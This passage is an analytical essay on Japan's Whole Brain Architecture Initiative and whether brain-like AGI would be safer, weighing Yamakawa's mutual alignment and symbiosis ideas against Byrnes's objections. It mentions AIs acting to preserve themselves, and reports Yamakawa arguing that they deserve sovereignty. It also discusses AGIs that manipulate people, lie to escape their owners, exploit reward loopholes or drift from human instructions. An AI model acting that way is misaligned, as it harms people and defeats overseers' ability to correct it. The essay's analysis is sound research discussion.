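WBAI has responded to the shortage of knowledge mainly by trying to collect existing findings faster. Yuuji Ichisugi, a co-founder of the WBA seminars, gave one reason for the slow progress in his 2023 slides for AIST, a Japanese national research institute. He listed failures of self-described brain-inspired AI next to successes of methods that don't resemble the brain, and suggested that the people behind the failures hadn't understood both neuroscience and AI deeply enough. If he is right, part of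 the problem is a shortage of people who understand both fields rather than a shortage of findings, and software can help with that.

Yamakawa's group has used large language models to extract anatomical data from neuroscience papers. According to its report for fiscal 2023, which ended in March 2024, the group had put data from about 250 papers into a database (*Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, in KAKEN, Japan's public record of research grants). The group also worked on ways to check the credibility of the extracted data. *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) proposes steps toward automatically constructing BIFs for the whole brain.

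Language models have improved so much since then that reading the papers will probably stop being the main obstacle. But they can't extract connections that anatomists haven't found. The October 2024 revision of Yamakawa's manual also has fields in which a language model assesses whether a proposed mechanism could do what the HCD requires. This may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it adds little evidence about the brain, since the model's knowledge of neuroscience comes from the same literature the designers used.

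WBAI has also given researchers a place to publish. It held its first international workshop online in July 2024 with over 100 participants and scheduled a second for February 2025, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *[Call for Data & Papers] 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). Taniguchi spoke at the third, held that November as part of a conference on neural networks. ICONIP (2025), the conference's program, states that accepted BRA data will be archived in a citable form, which gives neuroscientists some academic credit for contributing.

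The datasets so far include one on part of the hippocampus from the first workshop, the cortical one by Yamauchi and colleagues, and one that combines the hippocampus with the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Yamakawa co-authored all three and helps manage the publishing platform, although he took no part in the editorial decisions on the cortical dataset. Such overlapping roles are normal in a young field, but they mean WBAI still has to show that many outside groups will contribute.

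The funding is also modest. The grant that supports much of this work is worth ¥74.36 million, or about half a million dollars, and runs from June 2022 to March 2027. Flourish reportedly raised about a thousand times as much in one funding round.

### What exists and what is still a plan

In its February 2019 lecture *The Future of AI*, WBAI kept to its target of 2030 for a human-like AGI. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2023) set out a technical route to a finished system in *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*.

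On 30 May 2025, Yamakawa and colleagues presented the Brain-morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS), their response to the trouble with building large-scale systems. Besides the choice between spiking and more abstract networks, it offers developers four kinds of test, which are not equally informative about whether the software resembles a brain:

| Test | What a good result would show |
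|---|---|
| Performance on the task | The software works, though very unbrainlike software may work too |
| Match to the BRA's structure | Developers followed the specification, which may itself be wrong |
| Match to neural activity | The software and the brain may be computing similar things |
| Simulated lesions | The software fails in the way a damaged brain fails |

The last two are the most valuable, because they compare the software with a brain and not just with WBAI's description of one. They are also the most demanding, because developers need recordings from the right circuits during a comparable task, and a circuit built as an abstract network has no individual spikes to compare with those of real neurons. Jonas and Kording's result is a reason for caution about lesions, since very different mechanisms can fail in the same way, but a detailed match to many different brain injuries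 would be much harder to get by chance.

Yamakawa's group plans a test of this kind in the grant project. Other teams in the same research program are running neuroscience experiments on how animals change their behavior. The group intends to build software from its HCDs, run it through virtual versions of some of those experiments, and compare its behavior and activity with the data. A mismatch would give the group a reason to reject an HCD that had passed every check on paper.

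WBAI's collaborators have built working software models of a few brain functions. Besides the robot that locates itself, Taniguchi describes a 2022 model that finds sounds and words in speech and whose structure follows the brain's anatomy. The combined hippocampus and amygdala dataset is an early example of merging, but it merges data rather than working models. Taniguchi expects a model built from it to let a robot adapt its navigation to emotion, but the group has not yet built that model.

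A 2019 prototype joined modules for perception, language and reward learning, but its designers used only a rough idea of what the main brain regions do. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) extended BRA-driven development so that developers could express the entire brain as connected probabilistic models. In his November 2025 slides, Taniguchi still listed problems of scale and implementing the whole-brain reference architecture on real robots among the steps ahead.

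WBAI is still working toward the first milestone on Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap, a BIF for nearly the whole brain. Its database is meant to cover the entire brain, but in 2024 Ashihara and colleagues were still proposing how to build BIFs for every region, and the grant report for fiscal 2023 listed wider anatomical coverage as future work. WBAI has HCDs for some regions but no integrated software for the whole brain, which is supposed to come before the search for a working AGI. With about four years left, the 2030 target looks very unlikely to be met unless much more capable AI takes over most of the work.

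Taniguchi also proposes updating the program's modules with transformers. He asks how researchers could map a large language model onto the BRA, and whether they could make such a model more like a human brain. The plan to convert other people's AGIs depends on the answers to these questions, but he leaves both open in his slides.

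## Would a brain-like AGI be safer?

The program's new goal is to convert AGI, whoever builds it, to a brain-like design. Safety is now the main reason to do this, so the case for the goal depends heavily on whether a brain-like AGI would be safer.

Yamakawa argued in 2024 that a brain-like AGI would be safer. He starts from the premise that AGI and then superintelligence will appear in many forms, and he doubts that people can keep them under control. He also thinks current alignment research is limited because it treats a superintelligence as a tool. Advanced AIs may act to preserve themselves and may react to their circumstances with something like pain or discomfort. If so, he argues, people who oppose discrimination should recognize them as a new kind of being with its own sovereignty and dignity.

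He therefore proposes "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligences respect each other's standing and work out their differences on that basis, whereas in ordinary alignment people adjust the AI to fit what they want. Each side would have to understand the other, which may be very hard if the superintelligence works nothing like a brain.

### A go-between

Yamakawa wants a human brain-like AGI to act as a bridge. It would think like a person, but at close to the speed of a superintelligence. People could match its computations to activity in the brain and so read them in human terms, including states such as pain and empathy. He calls this brain-based interpretability, and he lists five roles that such an AGI could play:

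- **Explainer:** it simulates human thought and behavior so that a superintelligence unlike the brain can understand people.
- **Messenger:** it explains to people how such a superintelligence thinks, and what superintelligences have concluded in discussions among themselves.
- **Preserver:** it carries on human culture, helped by human-like values and a body, perhaps a virtual one.
- **Successor:** it is humanity's descendant, and people accept it as such and support its future.
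- **Advocate:** it argues among superintelligences that living people should continue to exist, and it promotes their welfare.

Two of these roles would do little to protect anyone. A preserver could carry on human culture, and a successor could thrive, even after the last person had died.

The other three would help only if the AGI had the right motives. An explainer that can simulate people accurately would also be useful for manipulating them. People could inspect a messenger for signs of lying, but they still wouldn't know whether the superintelligence had lied to the messenger. An advocate has to care about people and have some influence over AIs that may be far more capable than it is.

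### Where motives come from

Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part, gives the main reason to doubt that a brain-like design would supply those motives. His argument is about any AGI that learns the way the brain does, not WBAI specifically.

Byrnes estimates that the learning part, which includes the whole cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain. The steering part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that even compassion and the desire for justice come directly or indirectly from the steering part's innate drives. Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will have to choose its rewards, and he thinks the wrong choice will produce an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die.

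The temporal-difference equation from the basal ganglia example describes how to learn from the reward r, but someone has to decide what r measures. Suppose an AGI can choose a plan that earns its owner 10 and costs a stranger 30, or a plan that earns its owner 6 and harms nobody. If r counts only the owner's earnings, the AGI learns to prefer the harmful plan. If r also subtracts half of any loss to other people, the harmful plan scores 10 − 15 = −5, and the AGI learns to prefer the harmless one. The learning system is the same in both cases, so an AGI with a perfect copy of the brain's learning system could still learn to disregard harm to others.

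Byrnes gives several reasons to think that kindness doesn't develop without the right rewards. If programmers set the reward to zero in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. Neuroscientists have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. The rodent findings are the better evidence because they come from real brains, but a human sense of justice may involve much more than a rat's parenting does. The existence of human psychopaths also supports his view, since some are intelligent and successful without caring much about anyone else.

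Byrnes's picture of the brain is controversial. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think that the cortex contains inborn, specialized modules. If they are right, some of human social nature lies in the part of the brain that Byrnes considers blank. That would help Yamakawa only if WBAI's data captured it. A map of which cell populations connect to which might not, because it leaves out the strengths of individual connections, where inborn tendencies might be stored.

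The objection would be much weaker if WBAI also copied the regions behind social drives. Its anatomical database is meant to include the hypothalamus, but its work on function has mostly covered other regions and doesn't explain how a brain comes to treat another person's suffering as bad. In 2021 Yamakawa reported studies of the claustrum (a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex), the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and signals between areas of the neocortex. The later datasets described above cover the hippocampus, the cortex and the amygdala. Of all these regions, the amygdala is the most closely tied to social emotion, but Byrnes counts it as part of the learning system.

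WBAI could try to add such an explanation, but neuroscientists don't have one. Byrnes has made this question a main focus of his research for years and has only a sketch of an answer.

Turning a language model into a brain-like AGI could even make it less safe. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, and that this is why they usually follow instructions in a common-sense way. A system that learns by pursuing reward is more likely to exploit loopholes. If asked to make sure a program has no memory leaks, it might delete the program. On this view, engineers who made the conversion would lose the benefit of imitation and would have to solve the reward problem to make up for it.

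Byrnes overstates the contrast between brain-like AGI and language models, since developers now train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning too. He also doubts that these models can figure out much that people haven't already, which is harder to believe after the ARC-AGI-3 scores. But his point about rewards doesn't depend on that doubt.

### Are people a good model?

If WBAI managed to copy human drives, the AGI would have something like a human character, and ordinary human brains produce deceit and cruelty as well as kindness. Byrnes himself thinks copying human social instincts wholesale would be a terrible idea, because they include bloodlust and status-seeking.

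*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for using the brain as a guide to safety. It points out that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they handle unfamiliar situations well, explore safely, understand what others mean, and can cooperate. Since these abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, AI developers may be able to borrow them.

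Their paper evaluates seven ways to do this. One is to infer the brain's reward functions from data, which would address Byrnes's problem directly. Another is to use methods from neuroscience to study the inner workings of AI systems. The authors say that many of the proposals are at a very early stage, and they do not prove that an AI built to a brain-like plan would be safer than any other.

Mineault and colleagues warn that a naive replica of the brain's architecture would reproduce human weaknesses, such as war, bias and favoritism toward one's own group, along with the strengths. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't solve this, because the copy might differ in some physical detail or have different experiences, and even identical twins can lead very different lives. They recommend copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate.

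WBAI could be selective too, because its design consists of separate components and engineers could leave some out. That is an advantage over emulating a whole brain. But good and bad behavior may use the same circuits. For example, someone who is good at working out what another person believes can use that skill to comfort or deceive them.

Whether people behave well also depends on their circumstances. Mineault and colleagues note that societies encourage helpful conduct and discourage harm, which works partly because no individual is much more powerful than everyone else. Yamakawa's go-between would think at nearly the speed of a superintelligence, so ordinary social pressure might have little effect on it. How people have treated one another is therefore limited evidence of how a human-like mind would behave with that much more power.

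### Reading an AGI's motives

Brain-based interpretability is the most promising part of Yamakawa's case because, even if the AGI had bad motives, people might discover them in time. For it to work, the BRA has to be right about the brain, the software has to stay faithful to the BRA, and activity that matches the brain's has to reveal motives. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.8³, or about 51%. These figures are only an illustration, and the real odds could easily be worse.

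Errors in the BRA would be dangerous because they could give inspectors false confidence. If designers had wrongly labeled a component "empathy", inspectors would interpret its activity as empathy, whatever it was really computing.

The software might not match the BRA either. Yamakawa proposed the fidelity checks because software tends to drift from the brain during development, but an AGI would keep learning after it had passed them. Developers would have to repeat the checks for as long as the AGI was in use, even though it would think much faster than they did.

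Even if the BRA were correct and the software matched it, the AGI would be about as hard to interpret as a human brain, and neuroscientists can't reliably read a person's intentions from brain activity. In SCID, Yamakawa starts from the brain's wiring because activity in most of the brain is hard to interpret. That is also a good reason to doubt that anyone could find an AGI's motives in its activity.

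An AGI would be easier to study than a person in some ways, because engineers could record every component and rerun the same situation with one detail changed. In a system built on the actor-critic diagram, they could check how much value the critic gives to a plan that involves lying. A high value would be a useful warning, but they couldn't tell from it whether the AGI would be lying to save someone's life or to escape from its owners. The reasons would be somewhere in what the cortex-like modules had learned, which nobody would have labeled.

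Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability for a brain-like AGI:

1. Some of what it learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic.
2. If one item takes careful study, people will struggle to get through millions of them.
3. The AGI's knowledge and desires will keep changing as it runs.
4. A company that keeps pausing its AGI to inspect it may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

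Byrnes adds that these problems remain even if a brain-like AGI is easier to understand than a language model. This is a strong reply to Yamakawa's claim, although Byrnes wasn't answering him. Byrnes supports interpretability as one component of a safety plan, and Yamakawa's version of interpretability seems to deserve about that much weight.

Brain-based interpretability might be more useful for working out whether an AGI suffers. Mutual alignment requires people to know what an AI's interests are, and an AI's reports of pain are weak evidence because it could learn them from human text. The reports would be more credible if the AI's internal processing closely matched the way a brain processes pain.

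### Symbiosis without the brain

Yamakawa has broadened his approach to safety beyond brain-likeness, largely through the AI Alignment Network. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) suggests that advanced AIs of any design might converge on benevolent values under certain conditions.

On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a one-sentence statement for people to sign. Its signers say they believe that humanity's "most promising route to a sustainable future" is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. Early signers included the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and Tadahiro Taniguchi, who worked on the hippocampus model. The manifesto had nearly 200 signatures when Yamakawa announced *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, held that July.

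An online commenter objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment problem or the control problem, since otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. Another commenter replied that the manifesto implies more work on alignment and control, and that it is also about finding ways people could still do well if control fails. That goal is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if control fails, people will need the AI to have some reason of its own to treat them well.

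Yamakawa held four public dialogues between July and December 2025 for people interested in the manifesto but hesitant to sign it. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, someone asked him what humans could offer AIs. He answered that biological societies have developed robustness and redundancy over long periods, and that AIs could use these societies as a reference. This is a weak answer, because an AI could learn what it needed from them and then have no further use for them.

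The panel at the same event named four barriers to wider support:

- People who expect AI to overtake humans very quickly think it will dominate them, so symbiosis seems unrealistic.
- People from human-centered cultures, especially Western Christian ones, may find equality with AI hard to accept.
- Employees of AI companies can't easily endorse symbiosis in public when their employers describe AI as a tool.
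- Some people feel an instinctive fear of a more intelligent being.

Only the worry about speed is an argument against the manifesto. The other worries explain why people might hesitate whether or not the manifesto is right. The panel proposed stronger defensive technology, such as better cybersecurity, which would give AIs less incentive to attack. It also favored a society of many AIs with different values over a single dominant one. These precautions are sensible but don't really address the worry about speed, because if one AI pulled far ahead in a short time, the others might be unable to restrain it.

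The second dialogue discussed an "AI immune system", in which AIs would detect others that had gone wrong and quickly isolate them or shut them down. Kazuya Saginawa, who runs an AI company, asked how an AI society with diverse beliefs would judge what counts as going wrong. In *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa answered by separating facts from values. He expected disagreements about facts to shrink as evidence accumulates, and thought disagreements about values would need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. But people can't coexist with every value system, so somebody would have to write rules that exclude the dangerous ones and get powerful AIs to enforce them.

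At the same event, Yusuke Hayashi, a director of the AI Alignment Network, described his proof that an AI with the greatest intelligence theoretically possible would try to maximize the range of actions open to it, which would lead it away from human instructions. This result, which fits well with Byrnes's point, implies that intelligence alone doesn't make an AI cooperative.

Yamakawa's most detailed account of where cooperation might come from is the research plan in *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues, 2025). The plan proposes to study how AIs and people could form ethical norms by interacting, and to look for conditions under which cooperative norms are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents who break the norms do worse than everyone else and so don't spread.

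In a hypothetical case, AIs that cooperate earn 3 from each encounter. An AI that cheats a cooperator earns 5, minus a penalty p that the other AIs impose. Cooperation is stable if 3 > 5 − p, so the penalty has to be greater than 2. This calculation leaves out people, so AIs could develop a stable ethics among themselves while ignoring harm to humans, unless they also had a reason to punish that harm. The authors call convergence on a suitable ethics a hope, and they say it is unclear whether real cooperation with a much more powerful superintelligence is possible.

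This work now continues in the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which the AI Alignment Network launched on 1 January 2026 with Yamakawa as chairperson. In Yamakawa (2026), *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, he invited researchers on AI immune systems and emergent machine ethics to join, and said the chapter would formulate its mission later. He hasn't given up on brain-like AGI. In April 2026 he was still asking for nominations for WBAI's award for brain-inspired work, in *[Deadline Extended] WBAI Incentive Award 2026*.

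The symbiosis work mostly rests safety on how AIs of all kinds treat people and police one another, and it doesn't show that a brain-like AGI would have good motives. This makes Byrnes's objection less urgent for any single AGI, since other AIs might restrain a callous one. But those AIs would need a reason to protect people. Yamakawa and his co-authors propose to give early AIs their starting values with existing methods, such as imitating people and inferring rewards from human behavior. If those methods fail, the policing AIs may not care about people either.
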